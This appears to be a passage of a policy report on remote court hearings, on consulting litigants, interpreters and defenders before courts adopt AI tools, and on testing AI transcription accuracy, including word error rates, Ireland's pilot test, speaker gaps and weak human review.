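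Lawyers depended on staff to bring clients in custody to a telephone or video booth. Some clients spoke to their lawyers by telephone from a cell, where the sound was poor and the lawyer could not tell whether anyone else was listening. One criminal lawyer described advising clients under these conditions on whether to plead guilty. In the Stanford survey, 66.3% of defense lawyers agreed that the move to virtual proceedings had hurt communication with clients. The same separation of lawyer and client may have contributed to higher bail in Chicago.

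Byrom and colleagues warned that lawyers' methods of communicating with clients during a remote hearing depended on the client having several devices and reading and writing well. Some clients might therefore be unable to type a correction in time, even if they could have whispered it to their lawyer in court.

### Interpreters

Among professionals who had taken part in remote hearings with an interpreter, 70% of judges, 64% of court staff and 47% of lawyers said the remote format had caused difficulties. Of the judges who had seen these difficulties, 59% said the client sometimes or often could not see the interpreter, and half said the interpreter was sometimes or often inaudible.

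Interpreters told the researchers that they usually knew nothing about the case beforehand, sometimes not even what type of hearing it was. At court they would have had a short conversation with the person they were interpreting for, to learn how he or she spoke or signed, but in remote hearings they did not. They also found it harder to interrupt when people spoke too fast. Deaf people could miss part of a sentence if the screen froze for a second, or if they blinked or glanced away.

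In January 2021, HMCTS added linked virtual rooms to its video platform so that interpreters could interpret while someone was speaking. Sign language interpreters considered this a significant improvement. Some staff used the rooms regularly and confidently, but others did not know how. Of the judges who had received training or guidance, 48% said it should have covered interpreters and similar support but did not.

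The public survey left out the immigration and asylum tribunals because HMCTS held too few postal addresses for the people in them. A high proportion of cases in these tribunals need an interpreter, so the survey could not show how people with interpreters fared in the courts that use them most.

### Disability, vulnerability and following the hearing

People who did not get the support they needed fared much worse than others in the HMCTS survey. Among remote users whose requests for support had not been met, 39% could understand what was happening in the hearing, compared with 78% of those whose needs had been met and 82% of those who had no support needs. Only 26% of people with unmet needs felt that the court had taken their views into account, compared with 69% of people whose needs were met.

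Of the people who needed support, 58% told the court, and the court granted about two thirds of their requests, so only about four in ten asked for support and got it. Magistrates worried that they knew less about people on a screen and might miss a need that would have been obvious in the courtroom. One claimant with depression said afterwards that they should have mentioned it and asked for breaks.

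In remote hearings, 75% of vulnerable people understood what was happening, compared with 84% of other people. But 57% of vulnerable people who attended remotely felt able to express their views, compared with 46% of those who went to court. Some disabled people and victims of abuse were relieved to avoid the journey, the court building or an ex-partner. Requiring all vulnerable people to attend in person would therefore harm some of them.

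Technical trouble also made hearings harder to follow. Of the people who had it, 65% understood what was happening, compared with 85% of those who had none. Others did not understand because nobody had explained the procedure. Some hearings began without an introduction, and one defendant said everybody else seemed to know what was going on, "so they just started."

Judges were more pessimistic about remote hearings than the public. Among judges, 47% thought they gave people less chance to have their voice heard, and 63% thought self-represented litigants communicated less effectively. Yet 68% of self-represented litigants heard remotely felt able to express their views, and remote users overall were more likely to be satisfied than people who had attended in person (63% against 56%).

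The type of court explains part of this disagreement. Remote users came mostly from family courts, civil courts and tribunals, while people who attended in person came largely from the criminal courts. Tribunal judges were much less worried than other judges that people went unheard, and tribunal users were among the happiest. In employment tribunals, 73% of remote users felt able to express their views, against 47% of those who attended in person. In the criminal courts, only 30% of remote users did. The judges and the public were also answering different questions. A litigant knows whether she had the chance to speak, but the judge is better placed to know whether she left out something important.

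### The litigants who preferred Zoom

Quintanilla and colleagues found that people without lawyers came away from online hearings thinking they had been fair, which the researchers had not expected. Of those who attended remotely, 74% wanted to do so again. Of those who went to court, 75% wanted their next hearing to be in person too, down from 88% who had wanted an in-person hearing beforehand.

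The benefits were clearest for defendants, who in these courts are mostly tenants, debtors and parents. In person, defendants rated the court process as less fair and satisfactory than plaintiffs did (4.35 against 4.72 on a six-point scale). In remote hearings, the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably. Defendants also found remote hearings less stressful. Among all litigants, 37% of those who attended remotely had to take time off work, compared with 59% of those who went to court, and 5% had to find childcare, compared with 15%.

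The researchers then compared outcomes in 389 eviction cases. Tenants were evicted after 66% of in-person hearings and 44% of remote ones, mainly because more remote cases ended in a settlement. Only 72 of the hearings were remote, and litigants were not randomly assigned to them. Some of the courts also used Zoom's "breakout rooms" to offer tenants a mediator or brief advice from a lawyer. This help may have done more for tenants than the video did, and a court could also offer it at the courthouse.

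About 70% of remote litigants used a smartphone, and smartphone users were no more likely than others to have technical trouble, feel stressed or lack confidence in their device. Technical trouble was associated with hardships such as having to borrow a device, pay for data or travel to get a signal. A court that wants to find the people at risk should therefore ask about those hardships rather than the type of device.

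This finding conflicts less with the English complaints about phones than it seems to. In England, a phone was a handicap largely because people could not use it to attend the hearing while also talking to a lawyer or reading the case papers. The Indiana litigants had no lawyer, and people who would be alone in the courtroom anyway lose much less when a hearing is remote.

### People the surveys missed

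The Indiana researchers sent survey invitations by text and email and included only people who confirmed they had attended a hearing. In a typical week, they lacked working contact details for 82% to 91% of the parties they wanted to reach. Of the roughly 23,500 people they contacted, about one in ten finished the survey. Only five answered in Spanish, and the researchers say they cannot draw conclusions about language barriers from their results.

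The English survey had similar gaps. Response rates were very low in some types of court, and the researchers tried to interview victims and witnesses who had attended remotely but did not manage to interview any.

A survey of people who attended remote hearings can greatly understate how many had trouble, because it misses those who never connected. Suppose that 100 people are due at remote hearings and 20 cannot connect. Of the 80 who do, 8 have technical trouble. A survey of those 80 would find a problem rate of 10%, but 28 of the 100 had a problem, including the 20 the survey missed, whose problem was the most serious. Similarly, a survey of tenants at the Philadelphia courthouse would have missed those whose long journeys had kept them away.

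Surveys can also miss trouble among the people who answer. Law students watched recordings of 150 of the Indiana hearings and noted sound problems for 24% of the unrepresented defendants who appeared on Zoom, and picture problems for 22%. In the survey, only 9% of remote defendants reported any technical difficulty. The two groups were not identical, and the students may have counted faults too small to bother anyone, but defendants also could not report missing something if they didn't realize they had missed it.

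A court can count the people who fail to connect without a survey, because it knows who was due at each hearing and can log who joined, who dropped out and whether the hearing continued without them. It should also separate people who tried to join and failed from people who never tried, because a default judgment can follow in both cases.

### Whom to test an AI tool on

A transcription or drafting tool depends on some of the same things as a remote hearing, such as clear sound, a shared language and people who know how to object. Although these surveys didn't cover AI, the barriers suggest that a court should check a tool separately for four groups.

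**Speakers with accents or speech impairments.** Poor sound was a leading complaint in the surveys, and it would also affect transcription software. Interpreters working from home struggled to hear defendants when the dock had no microphone. Software would have the same difficulty, and an unfamiliar accent or a stammer could add to it. The software may also make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. To detect this, the court would have to keep the recording, have a person check a sample of transcripts against it, and count the errors for each speaker. An average over the hearing would mostly reflect whoever talked most, usually the judge and the lawyers. The court should also note where each speaker was and what equipment they used, and invite them to state their first language and any speech impairment. It should keep those answers out of the file the judge reads.

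**People who need an interpreter.** In an English transcript, the interpreter's words appear as the witness's. Only the original answer can reveal an interpreter's mistake, and when the interpreter works through a separate call or a linked room, part of the exchange may be missing from the court's recording. The court would have to record the language, whether it kept the sound from every channel, and each time the interpreter asked for a repetition or corrected something. A second interpreter could then check a sample. The court should also log requests for an interpreter that it refused or met late. Otherwise, a person who struggled through the hearing in English would be recorded as needing no help, and the software's errors would look like that person's own confused answers.

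Inviting people to check and correct a transcript does little for those who read poorly, are blind, have only a small phone screen or are in a cell without a device. The court would have to record whether each person received the transcript in a form they could use, whether anyone went through it with them, and whether they asked for a correction. It should compare these requests with the errors found by its own checkers. Suppose the checkers find serious errors in 10% of transcripts for lawyers and self-represented litigants alike, but lawyers request corrections in 8% of their cases and self-represented litigants in only 1%. More of the errors in the self-represented litigants' transcripts would then go uncorrected. Letting people request corrections by telephone while listening to the recording would help some of them.

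**Some people may never be told that a tool was used.** Someone who believes that a person typed the transcript or wrote the first draft of an order has no reason to look for the kinds of mistake that software makes. In England, some hearings began with an explanation of the rules and others did not, and notices about AI could easily be as uneven. A note in the case file that the court used a tool will not show whether the parties knew. The court would have to record separately when and how it told each person, in what language, and whether they had a chance to object before the judge relied on the result. It should then ask a sample of people whether they remember being told. If the court's log shows that everyone received a notice but half the people asked did not know software was involved, the notice is not working.

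## Whom to consult before introducing an AI tool

Some of the trouble with remote hearings was predictable. Interpreters knew they needed a few minutes with a witness beforehand, and defense lawyers knew they gave much of their advice by whispering to clients in the courtroom. Courts had little time to consult them in 2020 and mostly consulted other public offices. Courts now have more time, but the committees advising them on AI still consist largely of judges and court staff.

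### Whom California's courts asked in 2020

On 16 March 2020, three days before California's stay-at-home order took effect, the leaders of the Imperial County court met the county executive's office, the district attorney, the public defender, the county's own lawyers and the child support agency. According to the court's press release, quoted by PPIC, the aim was to follow the governor's instructions while protecting "the rights of everyone impacted" by the criminal and juvenile systems. Everyone on the list represented a public office. The public defender could speak for defendants in general, but the list includes no defendants or groups representing them.

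Defendants could have helped with at least one problem, because they were the best judges of which court instructions were unclear. One court said it held fewer remote arraignments for people who were not in jail, because it was hard to give those charged with misdemeanors clear notice and instructions.

Orange County's court issued its order on zero bail, longer deadlines and remote hearings despite criticism from the district attorney and the public defender, who may have objected to different parts of it. The passage that PPIC quotes mentions the criticism and notes that the court had always consulted both offices, but it does not describe the objections or respond to them. A court may be right to overrule its critics in an emergency, but when prosecutors and public defenders, who are usually on opposite sides, both object, it should at least write down why it is going ahead.

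Defendants contributed little to the advice before the change or to the later evidence on efficiency, which came mainly from court workers.

### What each group knows

Judges know which parts of a transcript they would go back to and how much checking they would really do at the end of a long day. Clerks know what the files are like, including which forms arrive handwritten and which documents people upload under the wrong name. They also know who would have to correct the software's mistakes.

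Technical staff know where the recordings would go and what software the court already has. The New York Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) shows why a court should ask them early. In summer 2024 nearly 100 judges, court lawyers, law clerks and librarians tried four AI legal research products, and most favored buying the ones from Lexis and Westlaw. Technical staff checked the products' security only after that, and Westlaw's product failed the check. The report also mentions that New York's video hearing platform has AI transcription and translation built in. A court can therefore acquire an AI tool without deciding to buy one, and its technical staff may be the first to notice.

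A court reporter, who takes down the hearing word for word, can stop a witness who nods instead of answering aloud, or two lawyers who talk at once. Reporters therefore know how often a usable record depends on somebody interrupting, which software working from a recording cannot do. Interpreters may be the only people in the room who understand both the question and the original answer. Sign language interpreters also know that when a deaf witness signs, a microphone picks up only the interpreter's voice.

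For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former US public defenders and one investigator, all of whom were most concerned about confidentiality. The interviews dealt with the defenders' own use of AI, but the same concern applies to a court's microphone on the defense table, where it matters whether the microphone records whispered advice and who can search the text afterwards. One lawyer thought that judges' orders to disclose any use of generative AI were unenforceable, because nobody could agree whether the term covered autocorrect. A judge who had shown a draft to a few working lawyers would probably have heard this objection before issuing the order.

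A disability organization hears from many people with a particular speech impairment that a court may encounter only once a year. It can tell the court which of these speakers the software is likely to misunderstand, and whether a blind person could read and correct the transcript. Journalists attend hearings in which they have no stake. They know how long it takes to get a recording, and what happens when a wrong quotation or a protected name gets into print.

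Litigants know firsthand how court procedures affected them. A woman who represented herself can say whether she would have seen a notice about AI among her other papers, and whether she would have dared to tell the judge that the transcript was wrong. A former defendant can say how long he had to read a document before his hearing and whether he could keep it in his cell, details his lawyer may not know.

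### How to reach litigants and former defendants

An announcement of a consultation on the court's website will mostly reach lawyers. Researchers who surveyed litigants in Indiana lacked working contact details for most of the people they wanted to reach, so a court should also ask people in places they already go, such as the self-help desk, the corridor outside eviction court and the jail. New York is considering adding advice about AI to the leaflet it gives self-represented litigants at the start of a case. The leaflet could also include a telephone number for comments.

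People whose cases have ended can speak more freely. Someone with a pending case may be afraid of annoying the judge, and a defendant could say something that damages his defense. Public defenders and groups that help people leaving prison can put the court in touch with former defendants, and tenants' organizations may know people who lost their cases because they missed a hearing. A university or legal aid office should conduct the interviews and remove names before sharing the answers with the court.

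The court should also pay the people it consults. Cheong and colleagues contacted more than 150 lawyers personally and advertised widely, but recruited 17 participants. Their university could not pay government employees, and many defenders' offices do not let staff accept payment. Law professors were much more willing to talk, and made up six of the 17. A court that relies on volunteers can likewise expect to hear from advocates who have time to attend rather than litigants who don't. A tenant who would lose a shift needs pay, and perhaps childcare, an interpreter or the option to take part by telephone.

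A court doesn't need many of these conversations to discover problems, though it would need more to count them. Cheong and colleagues found that after about ten participants, further interviews added detail but no longer changed their main categories. A court might start with ten people from each group whose experience is likely to differ. It will learn more by showing them the notice it plans to send and a made-up transcript containing mistakes than by asking what they think of AI.

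### Who sits on the AI committees

Three US states have published the names and jobs of the members of their court AI committees. The counts below group current members by listed job. "Court staff" includes clerks and administrators.

| Committee | Members | Judges and court staff | Prosecutors | Public defense or legal aid | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 41 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
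| Georgia | 16 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Illinois | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | At least 2 |

None of the three committees lists an interpreter, a working court reporter, a journalist, a former defendant or a representative of disabled people among its members. Some members may have relevant experience that their job titles don't show. Committees can also hear from non-members, as New York's did from legal services providers, but members choose which questions to ask and write the recommendations.

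The New York court system's advisory committee on AI has existed since April 2024 and released its first annual report on 8 January 2026, according to the Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Besides judges and court staff, its members include seven lawyers in private practice, the Manhattan district attorney, the state attorney general, two legislators, an executive of a suburban legal aid society and a senior lawyer at Microsoft, whose Copilot Chat is among the tools the courts have approved. The Microsoft lawyer sat on the subcommittee on bias, while a different subcommittee drafted the policy on approved tools. Even so, a committee that includes a vendor's employee should publish who withdrew from which discussion.

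New York's courts also consulted more widely on lawyers' use of AI than on their own. The committee's proposed rule on court papers prepared with AI went out for public comment. The policy on how judges and staff may use AI went only to judicial leaders and senior administrators, who suggested revisions before it took effect in October 2025. The courts did not consult litigants on that policy, although it covers work on their cases.

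**Georgia.** The Judicial Council of Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence and Georgia’s Courts* (2025) is the work of a committee of ten judges, two clerks, a court administrator, and one representative each of the state bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders. Its subcommittee on "access to justice and community engagement" had five members, none of whom came from a community group. The committee acknowledges that it had no time for a broad survey, and recommends listening sessions, surveys and focus groups once the courts have permanent AI leadership. These would be for people in the judicial and court system, so they could still leave out litigants. The recommendation also includes a communication strategy to encourage "adoption, and acceptance" of AI. A court should keep that strategy separate from consultation, because people will notice if the decision has already been made.

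The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced its committee on 24 November. Ten members are serving or retired judges, and two work for the legal technology companies HaystackID and Spellbook. No member comes from a public defender's office or a legal aid organization. The committee will study privacy, safeguards and efficiency, and it could still invite defenders to advise it.

**The proposed federal task force.** The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* would set up a 15-member task force to study automatic transcription in the courts. The head of the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, would appoint all the members. Four would be federal employees, drawn from the institute, the courts' administrative office, court clerks, judges and prosecutors. Of the 11 from outside the federal government, one must belong to a professional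 association that specializes in making the official record, one must be a lawyer or other specialist in civil liberties law, and one must be a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a defective record. The bill does not specify who must fill the other eight places.

Every member would need expertise in the official record or its technology, which rules out most litigants. A staff lawyer for a federal public defender would apparently fit neither group, because that lawyer is a federal employee in a job the bill does not list. The task force would have to report on whether the software alters the words of people with accents or speech impediments, but the bill reserves no seat for anyone who represents them. Outside members would be unpaid apart from travel. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 19 March 2026, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it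 before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

A separate committee on the federal evidence rules has been drafting Rule 707, which would cover AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness. The rule would not govern a court's own transcription or drafting tools, but its history is a useful example of consultation. The Justice Department and the federal defenders both have a vote on the committee, a balance the proposed task force lacks.

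### A procedure in four steps

Suppose a county court wants to use automatic transcription in eviction hearings.

1. **Publish the intended use and the test standard.** The court writes a page or two in plain language. It explains what the tool records, who will read the text, whether the text will be the official record and what the court will not use it for. New York's subcommittee on bias warns of "function creep", in which people come to use a tool approved for a narrow administrative task in decisions. A published list of excluded uses makes that easier to spot. The court also states how accurate the transcripts must be, for which groups of speakers, and who will check. If it sets the standard only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the tool has already met.

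2. **Ask before signing the contract.** Interpreters may want the software to keep their channel separate from the witness's, and defense lawyers may want a switch that mutes their table. Both are cheaper to put into a contract than to add later. Georgia's committee advises courts to require documents on how a system works, what data it uses, how the vendor tested it and what the court can do about errors. The people consulted can say what else to demand. The court should also take this step when a supplier adds an AI feature to software it already owns.

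3. **Answer objections in writing.** The court groups similar comments, then says what it changed and why it rejected the rest. The evidence committee did this on a smaller question, whether the records of Native American tribes should count as genuine without a witness to vouch for them. As Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains, the committee asked the tribes, and those that replied strongly supported the change. The federal defenders objected, partly because tribes' record-keeping might vary. The committee recorded the objection, explained that it saw no reason to treat tribes differently from the many other governments already covered, and voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal for comment. Anyone reading the report can judge whether that was a good answer.

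4. **Ask again after the pilot.** The court goes back to the same people and adds some whose hearings the tool transcribed. New York tested Copilot Chat on more than 200 judges and employees, and most of the early feedback was positive. That is a fair way to learn whether staff like a tool, but none of the participants was a litigant. In the eviction court, tenants and landlords should see the results set against the published standard, and the court should answer them before it extends or renews the contract.

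The amount of consultation should depend on how the tool will be used. A tool that a judge uses privately to search old recordings needs less consultation than one that produces transcripts an appeal court will rely on.

### Delay and vetoes

Evidence supports two objections to consultation. It takes time, while people keep waiting for transcripts and trial dates, and some of those consulted stand to lose work.

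Rule 707 is the best example of delay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it redrafted the rule instead of sending it forward, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving toward shelving the project.

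Consultation on a pilot in one county can be quicker because the pilot doesn't have to pass through several committees, as a permanent rule for every federal court does. New York allowed less than two months for comments on its rule about court papers. A county court could allow six weeks for comments and take two more to answer them, while its technical staff check security and prepare test recordings. Lack of time is a weak reason for consulting nobody, since Imperial County's court called its partners together during the first weeks of a pandemic.

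A court can also estimate the harm from delaying a tool for consultation. Suppose it produces 200 transcripts a month and software would cut the wait for each from six weeks to one. A two-month consultation would make 400 people wait five weeks longer, which is a real harm. But a serious fault in the software could last as long as the contract. A three-year contract would cover 7,200 transcripts, and a fault in one in 18 of them would also affect 400 people, some of whom could lose an appeal. Consultation may not find the fault, and no study in this report measures how often it does.

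The worry about vetoes is strongest for court reporters. In *U.S. Rep. Hageman and U.S. Sens. Wicker and Welch introduce legislation* (2026), the National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) announces that it backs the task force bill, which bars outside members with ties to AI companies but reserves a place for a member of an association like NCRA. Reporters and vendors both have money at stake, so a conflict rule should cover both. Judges and clerks also have an interest, since the tools are supposed to save them work.

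An interested party can still be right. If court reporters say that transcription software garbles strong accents, the court can test the claim on its own recordings, and the result will not depend on who made the claim. The court should ask everyone to declare their interests and should not count comments as votes, because evicted tenants cannot organize hundreds of letters the way a professional association can.

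A seat on a committee does not give its holder a veto. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against Rule 707 in 2025, and the committee published the proposal anyway. The later comments were useful. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. It also requires a party to warn the other side before using such evidence.

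Delay has a different effect when people are already using AI. While the evidence committee redrafts Rule 707, lawyers can go on offering AI output under the existing rules. Commenters including the American Civil Liberties Union said this is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. A court that postpones a policy on chatbots leaves its staff to use them without one. Such a court should issue interim rules immediately and consult on the permanent version.

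## Testing AI transcription before courts rely on it

Once a court has published an accuracy standard for its transcripts, it must test whether the software meets it. The most detailed figures from any court so far appear to come from Ireland, where a 2026 test found errors in about 2% of words. That is probably accurate enough for finding a passage in a long recording. It does not show that the text could serve as the official record, because a missing "um" and a missing "not" each count as one error.

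### How software turns speech into text

Transcription software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the high and low frequencies in each. A neural network, trained on many hours of speech, then estimates which words most likely produced that pattern, taking into account which words often go together. A separate step usually divides the text between speakers.

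*Written evidence (POL0002)*, which Harrington submitted to a House of Lords committee, describes what happens when people speak less predictably than transcription software requires. Harrington is a linguist at the University of York who studies transcripts of police interviews. One speaker in the York data broke off mid-word: "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The software wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." The result is grammatical and sounds close to the original, so a reader has little reason to doubt it.

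Some errors occur because the microphone is too far from the witness or too close to a keyboard. Overlapping speech causes others. Harrington has seen software leave out whole stretches where two people talked at once, along with the words on either side, even though a person could easily make them out. Accents can also cause errors, and in tests on West Yorkshire speech, software transcribed "muddy" as "moody".

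Courtrooms also have their own vocabulary. Barristers pronounce "my lady" as "mee-lady", which ordinary software can transcribe as "melody", according to the University of Surrey. Researchers there trained a system on 139 hours of UK Supreme Court hearings and on legal documents. It made up to 9% fewer errors than leading commercial tools. That still leaves most of the errors, but the system was also more reliable with case names and judges' titles, and names are among the words a court most needs to get right.

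Speaker labels can be wrong even when every word is right. If a lawyer says to a witness, "The money was already gone," and the software attributes the sentence to the witness, the transcript records an admission that the witness never made.

In most of these cases the software misheard, putting the wrong words to sounds somebody made, but software can also fabricate text that has no basis in the recording. In one study Harrington cites, software turned the musical instruments at a band rehearsal into speech and lost most of what the musicians said. Koenecke and other researchers reported in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken to its transcripts of about 1% of the clips they tested. Courtrooms have plenty of pauses, coughing and shuffled paper, so a court should run the software on stretches where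 nobody speaks and count any speech in the transcript as fabricated.

### What the word error rate counts

Developers usually report accuracy as a word error rate. To calculate it, a checker compares the software's text with a correct transcript and counts three kinds of error:

**Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N**

S is the number of words the software substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words people spoke. The second example below comes from Harrington's research.

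| Spoken | Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate | Meaning changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I did not sign it | I did sign it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% | Yes |
| But yeah, no | Yeah I know | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 = 100% | Yes |
| Um, I, um, did not sign it | I did not sign it | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/7 = 29% | No |

The harmless transcript in the last row scores worse than the one in the first row, which reverses the testimony. A court could ignore "um" when scoring, as many testers do. It would have to set that rule before the test, along with rules for numbers and abbreviations, because such choices can change the score even when the software stays the same.

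A word error rate doesn't show how many serious errors the transcript of a full hearing contains. People speaking at 150 words a minute say about 45,000 words in five hours. At a word error rate of 2.2%, the transcript would have about 990 errors, or one every 18 seconds. Most would be trivial, but if one in 50 changed the meaning, about 20 would be serious. The word error rate would be the same if none were serious or if 200 were.

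A court therefore needs a separate count of serious errors. A workable definition is any error that could mislead a reader about who said or did something, whether, when or where it happened, or how much was involved. Dropped negatives and wrong names, amounts or speaker labels would all count. Two people should classify the errors independently, since they will sometimes disagree about which ones matter, and at least one should know the law that applies to the case.

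### Ireland's test

The Irish Courts Service tested its DAR AI Assistant on audio from courthouses nationwide because staff were worried about accents, dialects and "localisms". People checked more than 30,000 words of its output by hand and found 585 errors, which the Courts Service described as a word error rate of 2.2%, according to TheStory.ie. Poor audio was a far bigger obstacle than regional accents.

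The 2.2% error rate does not match the other two numbers. Dividing 585 errors by 30,000 words gives 1.95%, and the checkers looked at more than 30,000 words, so the rate would be lower still. A rate of 2.2% would mean more than 660 errors.

The figures may differ because the Courts Service averaged the error rates of separate recordings. Suppose one recording had 300 errors in 20,000 words (1.5%) and another had 285 in 10,000 (2.85%). Together they have 585 errors in 30,000 words, or 1.95%, but the average of the two rates is about 2.2%. Or the count of 585 may leave out one kind of error, such as inserted words. TheStory.ie published internal documents about the project with its article, but the article does not explain the difference. Another court should ask the Courts Service for the calculation before using either figure as a benchmark.

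The small discrepancy matters less than how the checkers worked, and the article mentions only that they checked the words manually. If they read the software's text while listening to the audio, they probably missed some errors, because people tend to hear the words they have just read. The count is more trustworthy if they typed their own transcript first and then compared the two.

The sample is also small for a national test. At 150 words a minute, 30,000 words is about 200 minutes of speech, or ten minutes from each of the 20 courthouses if spread evenly. That is enough for a rough national average but not for judging any one courtroom. The article also gives no separate rate for people speaking English as a second language, whose accents may be harder to transcribe than those of Cork or Donegal.

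The finding about sound is useful because courts can replace their microphones, whereas they have no control over witnesses' accents. Internal documents describe a separate project to improve courtroom audio and a proposal to give the software dictionaries of local terms.

The Courts Service has also shown that it will reject tools that do badly. According to the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*, the service held back a staff chatbot and a tool for anonymizing judgments, and in June 2026 it found an assistant for judges' case files unfit for purpose. The audio tool was the most successful, and its planned use, searching recordings, is undemanding. The test supports a small pilot of that use but would not justify replacing the outside firms that produce transcripts.

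### Whose words the software gets wrong

An average error rate can hide a large difference between speakers. Suppose the judge and lawyers speak 36,000 of a hearing's 45,000 words, and the software gets 1% of them wrong. A witness speaks the other 9,000, and the software gets 7% of those wrong. The transcript has 360 errors in the judge's and lawyers' words and 630 in the witness's, so the overall error rate is 2.2%.

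The best-known study of such gaps, by Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, found that commercial systems misheard Black speakers nearly twice as often as white speakers, according to AI CERTs. Those systems are now out of date. JD Supra's *The Future of Court Reporting* describes a January 2025 study by Chodroff and Patman in which current systems sometimes did better than human listeners. The article is promotional, but the systems have generally improved.

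A tool with a better average error rate can still transcribe a particular witness badly. When Harrington's group tested Whisper, the error rate for one speaker with a mumbling voice was 30%. Speaking speed also made a significant difference. Court forms don't record either trait, so a court that compares only accents or ethnic groups would miss these effects. It should also check how error rates vary between individual speakers and listen to the worst few recordings in full.

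None of this shows whether the racial gap has closed in the software a court is about to buy. The vendor may have figures, but they will probably come from other recordings, made with other microphones. The only reliable way to find out is for the court to test the software on its own recordings. It also needs to report the number of speakers and words behind each group's error rate, because a rate based on two speakers mostly reflects those two people.

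### Why a human check is weaker than it sounds

Courts often answer worries about errors by promising that a person will check the text. One county court in Ohio uses AI for first drafts because the employee who prepares its transcripts had more requests than she could handle. "Nothing is certified straight from AI," its judge told Court News Ohio. The rule is sensible, but its value depends on how many errors the checker catches.

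Harrington's group asked people to find and correct the mistakes in a transcript produced by software, but participants left many uncorrected. The software had turned "But yeah, no" into "Yeah I know", changing a denial into an acknowledgement, and only 40% of participants corrected it. Linguists attribute this to priming, in which seeing words beforehand leads people to expect them and so to hear them.

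This is one example from one experiment, and trained court reporters may do better. If each of a court's checkers had a 40% chance of catching a given error, two working independently would catch it 64% of the time, since both would miss it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. The real figure would probably be lower, because the second checker is likely to miss the same errors as the first.

Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. A reader who saw "Just post for keys for per yeah", another line from the York data, would know to check the recording, but would have no reason to check a mistaken "I did sign it". Software that produces fewer nonsensical sentences could therefore make checking harder, even as its word error rate falls.

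A court can test the people who check its transcripts as well as the software. It could mix transcripts with known errors into their ordinary work and count how many of those errors they find. It could also try different methods, such as having checkers listen to each answer before seeing the text. Listening first would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save, but the court would know how well its human review catches errors.

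### Tests and promises elsewhere

HMCTS, which runs the courts in England and Wales, finished testing AI transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber at the start of 2025. A year later, the courts minister told Parliament that the work "evidenced strong accuracy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026). Before relying on that result, another court would also need the error rates, a description of the recordings, and separate results for people who spoke through an interpreter, who are common in those hearings.

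The minister was answering an MP who had asked how anyone would identify, challenge and correct errors in criminal cases. Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks* reports that the government accepted the need for safeguards. *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* reports that HMCTS's study of transcripts for victims will examine whether the Ministry of Justice's own tool, Justice Transcribe, can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts, which contractors now produce. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told the New Law Journal that she expected the research to explore how to verify accuracy. The Law Society also wanted it to assess the effect on accuracy.

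The ministry is already piloting the tool for working notes. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* describes live transcription that replaces manual note-taking and then turns the text into "structured case notes and hearing documents". Turning the text into notes needs its own test, because the software could leave out a qualification or credit an argument to the wrong side even when the transcript is perfect. The transcript's word error rate would not reveal these mistakes.

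Lawyers are also starting to use transcription software. In September 2026 a Crown Court judge let six barristers record proceedings instead of taking notes by hand. The court called this "something of a leap into uncharted territory" (Rose (2026), in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*). If the barristers and the judge use different software, their transcripts could give different versions of the same answer, and only the recording could show which is right.

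AI transcripts also enter cases from outside the courtroom. In *Family justice “at risk” from AI transcription tools*, Hilborne (2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is damaging the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family justice. A court's test of its own software would not catch an error in a social worker's record of a conversation with a parent. The judge would have to ask how the record was made and whether a recording exists.

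India's Digital Courts 2.1 pilot transcribes orders dictated by judges, which is easier than transcribing testimony. Judges speak near a microphone, know what they meant to say and can correct the text immediately. Kerala requires its trial courts to use transcription software for witness depositions, where the speaker may be frightened, may switch between languages and may not be able to read the result. Published accuracy tests are hard to find for either use, and good results from dictation would be a poor guide to accuracy in depositions.

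In the United States, the National Center for State Courts has studied the benefits and risks of AI transcription. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes the technology as promising for courts that want to make transcripts more available and accessible. Those are good reasons to test it, but they don't show how accurate it will be in a particular courtroom. A court could produce far more transcripts but also more inaccurate ones.

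### What human transcripts are like

A fair test compares the software with court reporters, who also make mistakes, rather than with a perfect transcript. NCRA's national certification for reporters requires 95% accuracy at 200 words a minute, according to Inflexion Transcribe, a vendor's newsletter. At that accuracy, a reporter would make 2,250 errors in the five-hour hearing, more than twice as many as Ireland's software would make. But the 95% figure comes from a speed test, and reporters normally correct the text before certifying it. According to AI CERTs, courts require certified transcripts to be 99.5% accurate, which would allow 225 errors.

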